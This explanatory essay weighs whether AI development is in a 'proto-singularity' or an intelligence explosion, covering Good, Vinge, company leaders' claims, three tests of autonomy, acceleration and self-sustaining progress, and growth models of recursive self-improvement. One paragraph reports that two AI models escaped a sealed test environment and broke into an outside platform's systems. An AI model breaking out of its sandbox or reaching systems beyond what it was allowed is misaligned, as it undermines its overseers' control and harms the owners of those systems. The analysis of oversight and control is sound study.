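# Proto-singularity or intelligence explosion: how to judge the present stage of AI development

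## What the terms mean and what has to be judged

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and each generation speeds up the development of the next, so capabilities rise faster and faster. "The singularity" is a related but looser term that writers have used for at least three different things. "Proto-singularity" refers to an earlier stage, in which AI already helps build better AI, but people steer the work and the gains do not yet sustain themselves.

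In 2026, people began to argue publicly about which of these terms fits the present. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 477* (2026) that it is evident "we're in the early stages of the singularity". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters, describes other observers who see a more ordinary change and compare AI tools in research to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the terms mean, and the meanings are easier to settle.

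### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument six decades ago. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
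4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. The result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, with human intelligence left far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The second step matters because Good's loop requires a machine that can itself design machines. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. But AlphaGo Zero got better only at playing Go, not at designing Go programs, and people had written the procedure by which it learned.

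The fourth step is poorly supported. Good left the repetition implicit, as the research organisation Forethought notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and gave no reason to think that each round would bring as much improvement as the one before. If the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before, the process can continue forever without producing a machine much more than a fifth better than the first. Good showed that a loop could exist, but how strong it would be is an empirical matter, so "unquestionably" was too strong a word.

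Good also began from a machine that outdoes every person at everything. AI systems began to help with AI research long before that, so his 1965 argument is of little use for the long period in between, when machines do some of the work and people do the rest. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, but his guess that such a machine would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks rather good now.

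### Vinge and the three senses of "singularity"

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He argued that progress would be much faster once such entities drove it, and that they would create still more intelligent entities in even less time. He called this event a singularity because people would have to discard their existing models of the world when they reached it. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

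The word "singularity" predates Vinge's use of it. Vinge quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity" in human history, but thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Vinge also described a world in which the singularity never came, where computer hardware performance would level off because nobody had managed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

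*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term found in the literature. Three of them are enough for judging the present stage of AI development.

The mathematical sense is the strictest. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and quotes an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that shows how one could arise. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, so the speed doubles infinitely many times within that period. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally. Hutter thinks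 the laws of physics probably prevent it, and Forethought treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting before that point. A curve of this shape might still describe a long stretch of real progress before then.

In Vinge's own sense, the singularity is the point beyond which people can no longer foresee what happens, because minds better than theirs are making it happen. Yudkowsky (2007) gives the strong version, that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, one has to play chess at Deep Blue's level. That is true of the moves, though any spectator could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat an amateur. Because this sense describes the limits of observers, no benchmark of AI systems can show that the point has arrived.

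Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a looser definition, from the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2005. It describes the singularity as a period in which technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Clark's remark about "early stages" fits this definition best, since a point has no early stages. But the definition doesn't specify how rapid the change must be, so people can agree on every fact about 2026 and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

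These senses support one another less than their shared name suggests. Yudkowsky pointed out that extending today's smooth curves to 2099 contradicts the claim that the future beyond superhuman AI is unpredictable. Usage also keeps drifting. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution", which is closer to the start of Good's loop than to anything Vinge or Kurzweil described.

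### How a frontier model is made, and where the loop could close

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developing one starts when a researcher suspects that different data, a different network design or a different training procedure would help. Engineers turn the idea into code, and the team tests it on small models first because a full-sized attempt is too expensive to risk on an untested idea. The changes that work go into a training run, in which a very large number of chips adjust the model's internal values over weeks or months. The team then trains the model further on selected tasks and feedback. Next, the company tests what the model can do and how safe it is, and the results give researchers new ideas to try. The whole process depends on chips, electricity and money.

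AI can help at nearly all of these stages. Besides using it to write code, Toner and colleagues report, companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, work that once required human judgement. One company employee at the workshop had used AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built alone. But an experiment that takes a week on a thousand chips still takes that long when an AI system designs it, unless the system also finds a way to get the same answer with less computing.

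*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways the loop could close. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chips and the factories that make them. The paper puts the training of a new leading model at about three months, with some later refinements taking much less. A new chip technology takes many months to reach data centres in quantity, and a new factory takes years. These delays affect the generation time, which is the time from an AI system to the improved system it helped to build. The software loop's shorter generation time is one reason to expect it to close first. Another is that software work is entirely virtual and AI companies hold all the data about how they do it.

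### A working definition of proto-singularity

AI building better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, but whether it has begun depends on whose definition is used. Forethought applies the term to everything from cases in which people do almost all of the work to cases in which they do none, including loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement has therefore been going on for years in Forethought's sense, but had not started by June 2026 in Anthropic's. Calling the process assisted while people direct the work, and autonomous when they do not, removes the disagreement.

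"Proto-singularity" has no agreed definition and no single well-known source. A related term is "peri-singular", whose prefix means "around" or "near". It is the title of an essay by Pesce, who had discussed the singularity with Vinge. A year before announcing the singularity's early stages, Clark gave a more modest description, which Scientific American quotes: "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

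As a working definition, a proto-singularity is a stage in which AI measurably helps to build better AI, but people still set the goals, judge the results and supply the resources, and the gains do not yet sustain themselves. Anthropic describes something very similar as one of three possible futures. In it, AI development is "substantially automated", while people choose directions and check the results. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this future.

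The definition has two weaknesses. It is vague about when the stage begins. Forethought lists a 2016 project that used AI to find better training algorithms for neural networks, and on a generous reading of "measurably" the stage began with that project. The prefix "proto-" is a bigger problem because it suggests that a singularity comes next, which the definition doesn't imply. A loop in this stage may strengthen, stay as it is for decades, or fade.

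### Three tests

The definition contains three separate claims, and each becomes a test of whether the world has moved past the stage.

- The autonomy test: does AI do the work of AI development, including the choice of goals, without human direction?
- The acceleration test: is AI progress speeding up by more than added computing power, money and staff explain?
- The self-sustaining test: would progress keep speeding up if computing power and human effort stayed constant?

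These questions can have different answers, although in Good's story the answers all become yes together. Suppose robots do all the picking in an orchard and are free to spend the takings as they see fit, and they choose to buy themselves longer arms. They pick the low branches quickly. But if each extra length of arm costs more than the fruit it brings within reach is worth, the picking slows and then stops, even though no person has interfered. The robots pass the autonomy test and fail the other two. Toner and colleagues describe the same outcome for AI research, which they call a "fizzle". AI takes over more and more of the work, but its discoveries are too small to drive further improvement, and capabilities plateau.

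AI research could accelerate for a long time while remaining far from autonomous. Suppose a restaurant's machines for chopping, kneading and washing improve each year, and the kitchen turns out new dishes at a growing rate with the same staff and budget. The kitchen passes the acceleration test, but it is nowhere near autonomous, because the chef still chooses every dish and tastes every plate. Toner and colleagues describe one version of this in AI research, the "expanding pie", in which machines take over old tasks but researchers keep finding that progress requires new contributions only people can make. Progress may then be very rapid while people remain central.

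But if tasting takes a tenth of the working time and no machine can taste, even instant chopping cannot make the kitchen more than ten times as fast. The parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers began producing so much code with AI that human review became the new bottleneck.

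Acceleration can also occur without being self-sustaining. When AI takes over a loop, Davidson and colleagues expect an initial speed-up simply because the new workers are faster and more numerous than the old ones. If the loop is too weak, progress then slows down again. A year or two of acceleration is therefore compatible with either an explosion or a one-time speed-up. The self-sustaining test is meant to distinguish the two, but it is the hardest to apply because it depends on what would happen if a company froze its computing power and hiring. No leading company is going to do that for two years, so the result has to be estimated.

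### The order of work

After their workshop, Toner and colleagues doubted that new evidence would settle the argument in advance, because each side could explain away results that seemed to count against its view. When current models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress blamed limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automated more tasks, sceptics could reply that those tasks had been the easy ones. The best protection against this is to decide what would count as evidence before looking at it.

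1. Pin down the claim. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter which holds that these companies are close to fully automating AI research and development. That is a claim about autonomy. It could be true while the orchard runs out of fruit.
2. Pick the threshold, meaning the observable result that would mark the passage from one stage to the next, and write it down.
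3. Take the measurements: how much of the work AI does, whether it can choose problems and judge answers as well as carry out instructions, and how fast AI is improving once one subtracts the growth in computing power, money and staff.
4. Estimate the strength of the loop. The measurements describe the present pace, and this step asks whether the pace would keep rising without more resources from outside.
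5. Check the economy. AI that transforms its own development may change little elsewhere for a while, and Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence across all fields. A missing boom is thus weaker evidence against a loop inside the laboratories than it first appears, but it does count against any claim that the wider world has already entered a period of drastic change.
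6. Weigh the forecasts, and do it last. Forecasters work from the same measurements and the same guesses about the loop, so agreement among them may only mean that they share an assumption.

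## Turning descriptions of the present into claims that can be tested

Nobody can test the claim "we are in the singularity" until the speaker says what has changed and how fast it is changing. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) makes a start in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* by splitting the outlook of many people who work on AI safety into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, and so speed it up; that this will quickly produce systems far better than any human at almost every cognitive task; and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams notes that each claim combines a view about the direction of change with a view about its speed and scale.

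Nearly everyone quoted below, including people who find talk of a singularity absurd, accepts that AI is improving and that it helps to build AI. They disagree about speed and scale, which most of the well-known descriptions leave unspecified.

### What the company leaders have said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the period in three different ways within eighteen months. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", quoted in Fortune (2025), he wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI. He granted that this was not the same as an AI system updating its own code fully autonomously, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman was in effect claiming only that a proto-singularity had begun. His description is modest and fairly precise, and a good measurement of uplift, meaning how much more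 researchers get done with AI than without it, could show that the productivity figure is wrong.

A year later, Altman had dropped his caution, saying on a podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to Fortune (2026), he pictures the transformation starting while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal, whereas Kurzweil had in mind an unmistakable break. This makes the July remark almost impossible to refute, because it fits whether daily life changes drastically or stays the same.

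Then, on a podcast released on 6 December, Altman put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. AI had not gone backwards in those five months, so either the word's meaning had changed or Altman uses it loosely. He also said he was not very confident that developers could switch on full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for people. By his own account, then, nobody had switched it on, and AI had not passed the autonomy test. He wanted governments to limit how far AI may exceed people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". If people can still make such predictions, the singularity in Vinge's sense has not arrived either. Altman also predicted nanobots and a space elevator. It would be easy to check whether a space elevator had been built, but he gave no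 date for one.

Elon Musk has said since January 2026 that the singularity is here. Axios quotes the reason he gave in the summer: "AI is already superhuman at many things." Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* adds that he pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computer systems and solved open mathematical problems. But machines have long been superhuman at many things, including arithmetic. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that a singularity would have to be good at everything and change everything. Musk's evidence falls well short of that standard, though he never accepted it and has not offered another.

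The break-ins are the weaker half of Musk's evidence. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that this was plain incompetence in setting up the test. The models were also still trying to finish a task people had assigned, as one interviewee told Fortune, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The episode is a good reason to worry about security, but it has no bearing on whether AI development is speeding up.

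Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, says that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The image implies that AI will keep advancing until we reach the singularity, which is also the main fault of the prefix in "proto-singularity". Only a long levelling-off in progress would count against it. Hassabis' phrase also doesn't specify what level of AI capability would count as the singularity or how far away we are.

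Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. Taken literally, this is the most testable of the phrases, because anything that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals. Growth is slower than exponential if the doubling time lengthens and faster if it shortens. But exponential growth doesn't require a feedback loop, since a budget that doubles every year can produce it alone, and the phrase doesn't specify which quantity is doubling. Seth warns that from any point on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat. This applies to every leader quoted here, so a leader's sense of being at a turning point isn't evidence of being at one.

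Jack Clark made the most developed case in a lecture at the meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). In a later newsletter, *Self-sustaining space economies; AI for science progress*, he defined the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the advances. This definition differs from the three senses set out earlier, but it borrows the idea of speed from Kurzweil and the limits of human understanding from Vinge.

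That definition does not include self-improvement. Clark treats AI that builds its own successor as a forecast. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gave it a probability of at least 60 percent by the end of 2028. Later in May, his Oxford lecture *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026) listed it as a prediction for December 2028. By October, Clark thought 2027 was more likely. Unlike the description "foothills", these forecasts can be proved wrong on a known date.

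### An answer from Sydney

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied to Altman within a week, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, and they find neither in today's systems.

Riemer and Peter mainly argue that a language model's parameters are fixed by the time anyone uses it. The model learned nothing from the break-in at Hugging Face, and making a smarter one would take another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. This is correct, but Good's loop requires only a machine that can design a better one, and a model with fixed parameters could do that. Their stronger argument is that people start every training run and supply every goal, so current AI fails the autonomy test.

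Their other requirement may be impossible to test. Riemer and Peter hold that human and machine intelligence are too different to place on one scale. If so, no evidence could show whether AI had exceeded human intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage avoided this problem by choosing specific tasks. Live Science reports that they listed ten that AI should do at least as well as the best human experts, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases. The choice of tasks is debatable, but an AI system can clearly pass or fail them. However, they measure breadth of ability, and an AI system could get very good at AI research long before it could write a decent screenplay.

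### Anthropic's three futures

Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". A few months later, he told the IMF that the singularity was here. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about AI that builds its successor and the second is about the speed of science. A reader who treats "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement" as synonyms, as many news reports do, will think that Clark changed his mind.

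In one of three scenarios that Anthropic sketches, the trend stalls. More computing power and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or chips and electricity may run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, which has not bent. This is weak evidence, since a curve that will eventually flatten looks just like an exponential until it starts to bend. Anthropic expects large changes even if models stay at their present level, as people in the rest of the economy learn to use them.

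Anthropic thinks its evidence points to a future in which efficiency gains compound while people choose directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. It argues that this holds even if its model Claude never learns to pick good research problems, because people would set the direction, which is a small share of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. That supports a large gain, but Amdahl's law limits it. If setting the direction is 5 percent of the work, the whole can go at most twenty times as fast. For the gains to compound, the human share has to keep shrinking, or people have to do their part faster.

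In the third future, AI systems build their successors. The pace of AI development then depends entirely on computing power and on how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. AI would have passed the autonomy test, but it would be unclear whether it had passed the self-sustaining test, because if the efficiency gains stopped, progress would be limited by how fast people could build data centres. Anthropic also expects that most people would feel little immediate change, because even a very intelligent system would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

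### AI as a normal technology

The main competing view is that AI is a normal technology. The label comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expected its effects to take decades but did not expect them to be minor.

In a later note, Narayanan sets out a sequence of developments that people tend to confuse. Delegating a task to AI differs from automating it, and automating tasks differs from automating the whole process. Automating the process need not speed up progress, faster progress need not mean recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. Evidence for an early stage is therefore not enough to show that a later one has been reached.

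Narayanan also makes a testable prediction that there will be no discontinuity even if AI automates 100 percent of the tasks in most cognitive jobs. He argues that AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize, stays with people. He cites software as a precedent. Many companies now use AI to write nearly all their code, but they deliver software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode at that point.

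The precedent is informative but may not carry over, because a software company has to wait for customers to adopt what it makes, whereas an AI company can use its own improvements the same day. The prediction may also be hard to check. Narayanan himself argues that a rise in productivity is obvious at once, while real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If he is right, a discontinuity could go unrecognized for some time.

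The prediction doesn't depend on the present weaknesses of AI agents. Narayanan and his colleagues tested agents on open-ended research and found limits in their creativity and judgement, but he sets those results aside because developers might soon overcome the limits. He also welcomes the human bottleneck because it helps people stay in control. He thinks that control could break down under full recursive self-improvement, and he suggests that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. So his version of the normal-technology view doesn't rule out a closed loop.

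At Oxford, Clark argued that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology. He compared AI that builds its successor to a 3D printer that prints a finer print head for itself with no outside help, and said that no such class of technology has ever existed. Crowcroft thinks the idea is as old as flint tools, and in computing as old as the compiler, a program that turns code into a form that machines can run. Both men have a point, because tools have always helped people make better tools, but people using a compiler still have to choose which program to write next. Crowcroft calls Musk's talk of a singularity "nonsense", but he accepts that AI is slowly entering a stage in which it improves mainly by coding and optimizing itself.

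In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco centres on whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He has grown sceptical that this is the right discussion to have. In another post on his blog, Noahpinion, he writes as though the explosion had already begun, then points out how little has happened since. People still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck. Employment has held up, and productivity growth is decent but not amazing.

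The doubt is fair, although Smith is using "intelligence explosion" loosely there and a quiet first year is only weak evidence about the fifth. AI could become dangerous, or put many people out of work, without any loop closing. The loop could also close inside a few companies while slow steps such as getting building permits delay change elsewhere.

### The descriptions side by side

The table applies the three tests to each description. The second column gives the speaker's position, whether or not the evidence supports it.

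| Description | Tests passed, according to the speaker | What would refute it | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025: "larval" self-improvement | None; AI assists researchers | Researchers get no more done with AI than without it | What separates the larva from the adult |
| Altman, July 2026: "in the singularity" | Names none | Nothing, if it can begin while life looks normal | Which sense of the word he means |
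| Altman, December 2026: "on the eve of the singularity" | None; full self-improvement lies ahead | Years pass without a drastic speed-up | How long an eve lasts |
| Musk: "in the Singularity" | Names none; points to superhuman skills | Nothing, since machines will always excel at something | How many skills are enough |
| Hassabis: "foothills of the singularity" | None | Progress levels off for years | How high and how far away the summit is |
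| Amodei: "the AI exponential" | None; growing budgets alone could produce it | Doublings start to take longer, or come sooner | Which quantity doubles |
| Clark: the singularity has begun | None directly; the claim is about science | Science as a whole moves no faster, or people keep up with it | Whose understanding counts, and how to measure it |
| Anthropic: gains compound under human direction | Acceleration; not autonomy | Added resources explain the whole speed-up | Whether gains would compound with fixed computing power |
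| University of Sydney: not in the singularity | None | AI develops better AI with no person starting or steering the work | What "exceeds human intelligence" could mean without a common scale |
| Narayanan: a normal technology | None | Progress jumps once AI does nearly all specifiable tasks | How big a jump counts as a discontinuity |
| Smith: an explosion may matter less than people think | Sometimes writes as if an explosion had begun | Jobs and output change sharply soon after AI progress takes off | What would count as mattering |

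None of the people who announce a singularity claims that AI has passed the autonomy test or that progress would keep speeding up if computing power and human effort were held constant. The strongest statement about any of the tests comes from Anthropic, in a text that does not use the word "singularity". Clark and Narayanan therefore agree more about the present state of AI development than their vocabulary suggests. They disagree about what happens when AI does nearly all of the tasks, which nobody has yet seen.

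### Clark's lecture, taken apart

Clark's lecture is worth examining closely because it contains evidence. Its claims about science, AI development and the economy need to be checked in different ways.

Clark's conclusion about science in the lecture is that "the singularity is here". He explains the singularity as a future in which AI drastically increases the overall pace of science and technology, so that people struggle to keep up. He then says the most important implication is that science as a whole will speed up "in the coming years". If a drastic speed-up of science defines the singularity and is still to come, then the singularity has not arrived yet. Clark is more careful when he introduces his evidence, saying that 2026 brought the "first signs" that AI systems may be capable of frontier science.

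The evidence is of three kinds. Clark starts with achievements: solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, largely AI-designed drugs in trials, and laboratory equipment that AI systems operate remotely. Each is a claim that something has happened at least once, and anyone can check it. But a drug in a trial is not yet a treatment, and a list of firsts doesn't show how fast the whole field is moving.

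Clark reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, rose from 8 percent in January 2025 to 67.7 percent in October 2026. Clark also reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems curated by mathematicians, rose from 2 to 94 percent in about two years. These figures show a steep rise in what AI systems can do, but they do not measure the pace of science.

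Clark's last piece of evidence, an anecdote, may be the best of the three. Physicists wrote 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties, but it kept giving several of the answers that had been marked wrong. The experts rechecked their own calculations, found subtle errors, and revised their answers, which brought the score to 49 out of 50. This bears on the other half of Clark's definition, that people fail to keep up. The specialists had fallen behind the model on their own problems, but they caught up once they knew where to look, so the episode also shows people roughly keeping up.

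To test that half of the definition properly, one would have to measure discovery and understanding in the same unit. This is possible in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof that no human yet understands. One could count the important results that a machine has verified but no specialist can explain, and see whether the number grows from year to year. Clark's definition would also need to specify whose understanding counts. No single person has been able to follow all of science for centuries, and this wasn't considered a singularity, so the sensible unit is probably the community of specialists in a field.

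Clark claims less about AI development than his title suggests. He says that AI "is contributing to its own development", and supports this with the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers now produce. This is a claim of assisted self-improvement, and one could refute it by showing that AI companies would work just as fast without their own models.

The rest of what Clark says on the subject is inference. He argues that frontier science requires creativity, so AI systems that succeed at science should be able to generalize to many other areas, including AI research, "which could have an explosive effect on innovation". This inference could fail at the step from science to AI research. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but finding out whether a new training method works on a frontier model may require spending months and a great deal of money training one. Clark also says that companies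 like Anthropic will have to decide how much oversight to apply to AI-driven research, which assumes that people can still decide. And he notes that companies can create any number of virtual researchers as long as they have enough computing capacity, which is the condition the self-sustaining test is about.

Clark says AI "is altering the economic trajectory of the world", which could hardly be false because he gives no size or date. He also makes an unusually exact claim, that US output could reach 44 trillion dollars by 2030 if AI systems can complete a broad range of tasks autonomously and businesses adopt them quickly. The American economy produced about 31 trillion dollars in 2025, so this would take growth of about 7 percent a year. Clark doesn't say whether the figure includes inflation. If it does, 7 percent would be a strong boom, and if it doesn't, the economy would be growing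 at about three times its usual rate. Either way, a shortfall in 2030 would not refute the model behind the number, because Clark could reply that one of the two conditions had failed. To make the claim testable, he would have to say in advance how much autonomy and how much adoption he has in mind.

Clark also concedes to the normal-technology view that large numbers of proposed drugs are of little use if only a handful can be tested. He asks the policymakers in his audience to help remove such bottlenecks. Narayanan would probably agree with Clark's point, but would expect the bottlenecks to slow progress for longer.

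### When people agree on the test

Riemer and Peter could accept every fact in Clark's lecture and still deny that the singularity has begun, because they define it as a system that improves itself, while Clark defines it as science that goes beyond what humans can understand. No measurement will settle this disagreement about what "singularity" means.

van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reports a more promising kind of dispute. After Altman's remark in July, two South African experts agreed on the test for a singularity and disagreed about the verdict. Two people in that position cannot both be right, and they cannot blame the dictionary. Either one of them has a fact wrong or they are reading the same evidence differently, and a better measurement could change somebody's mind.

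## Which kinds of growth would count as an explosion

An intelligence explosion is easier to pin down than a singularity, because most people who model one start from the same equation. Let A be the capability of AI systems, on a scale where a higher number means that they get more research done. (How to choose such a scale is a hard problem of its own.) Then

rate of improvement = k × A^p

where A^p means A raised to the power p. The number k sets the pace at the start. The growth exponent, p, sets how strongly better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. With p at 0 there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. With p at 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement. With p at 1.2, doubling A multiplies the rate by about 2.3, and with p at 0.8 by about 1.7.

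### Three curves from one equation

Suppose that A is 1 today and k is 1 per year, so that every curve sets off at the same speed. With t for the number of years, the solutions are:

- for p = 0.8, A = (1 + t/5)^5
- for p = 1, A = e^t, where e is about 2.718
- for p = 1.2, A = 1/(1 − t/5)^5

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
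| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the curves would be hard to tell apart with a rough measurement. After four years, the third curve is 57 times as high as the second, and at year five it is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

The doubling times explain this. When p is 1, A doubles every 8.3 months forever. When p is 0.8, the first doubling takes 8.9 months and each later one takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. When p is 1.2, the first doubling takes 7.8 months and each later one takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. These shrinking intervals add up to 60 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Yudkowsky's self-improving computers, which are the case p = 2, also go through infinitely many doublings in a finite time.

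### Where the exponent comes from

To give p a meaning, people who model AI research have mostly borrowed from the economist Charles Jones, who published a model of research and growth in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to go twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI researchers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicate text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training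 data.

If the number of human researchers stays constant, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth in this model is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

Now let AI do the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available for research, C, times the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research work. If A measures that efficiency, L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes

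rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

When C is held constant, the part in brackets is also constant, so this is the equation from the start of the section, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning that extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. Because C is constant and L excludes people, this condition also expresses the self-sustaining test in symbols.

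### Two numbers called r

Much of the literature instead uses the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

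Suppose each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. The two researchers then need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two researchers finish the next three papers in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so all the doublings are over within eight months.

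Ideas get harder to find in both stories. In the first, the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers, which doubles each time, while in the second it grows more slowly. This makes r about 0.63 in the first story and about 1.7 in the second.

In Jones's terms, r is λ/β. The percentage growth rate of A is δ × L^λ / A^β. When research labour L grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate stays steady only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which happens when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. Cumulative effort that grows at a steady rate doubles as often as the yearly effort added to it, so A also doubles λ/β times for every doubling of cumulative effort.

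The two numbers are closely related, because

p − 1 = λ − β = β × (r − 1)

and β is positive. So p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, and a reader who only wants to know which side of the border a model falls on can use either.

Papers also use the letter r for both quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the exponent that is called p here, while Tadepalli uses r for λ/β, as do Eth and Davidson. Confusing the two can change a forecast considerably. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, then r = λ/β is 2 and p is 1.4. With A and k both starting at 1, the curve reaches infinity after two and a half years, but someone who mistakes r for the exponent will expect it after one year. The mistake matters little when β is close to 1, so it is easy to overlook. For example, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the central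 estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which give an r of 1.386 and a p of 1.39.

### What the equation assumes about researchers

One doubtful assumption in applying Jones's model to AI is that research labour is a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The assumption is no more plausible when the weak researchers are copies of a mediocre AI system.

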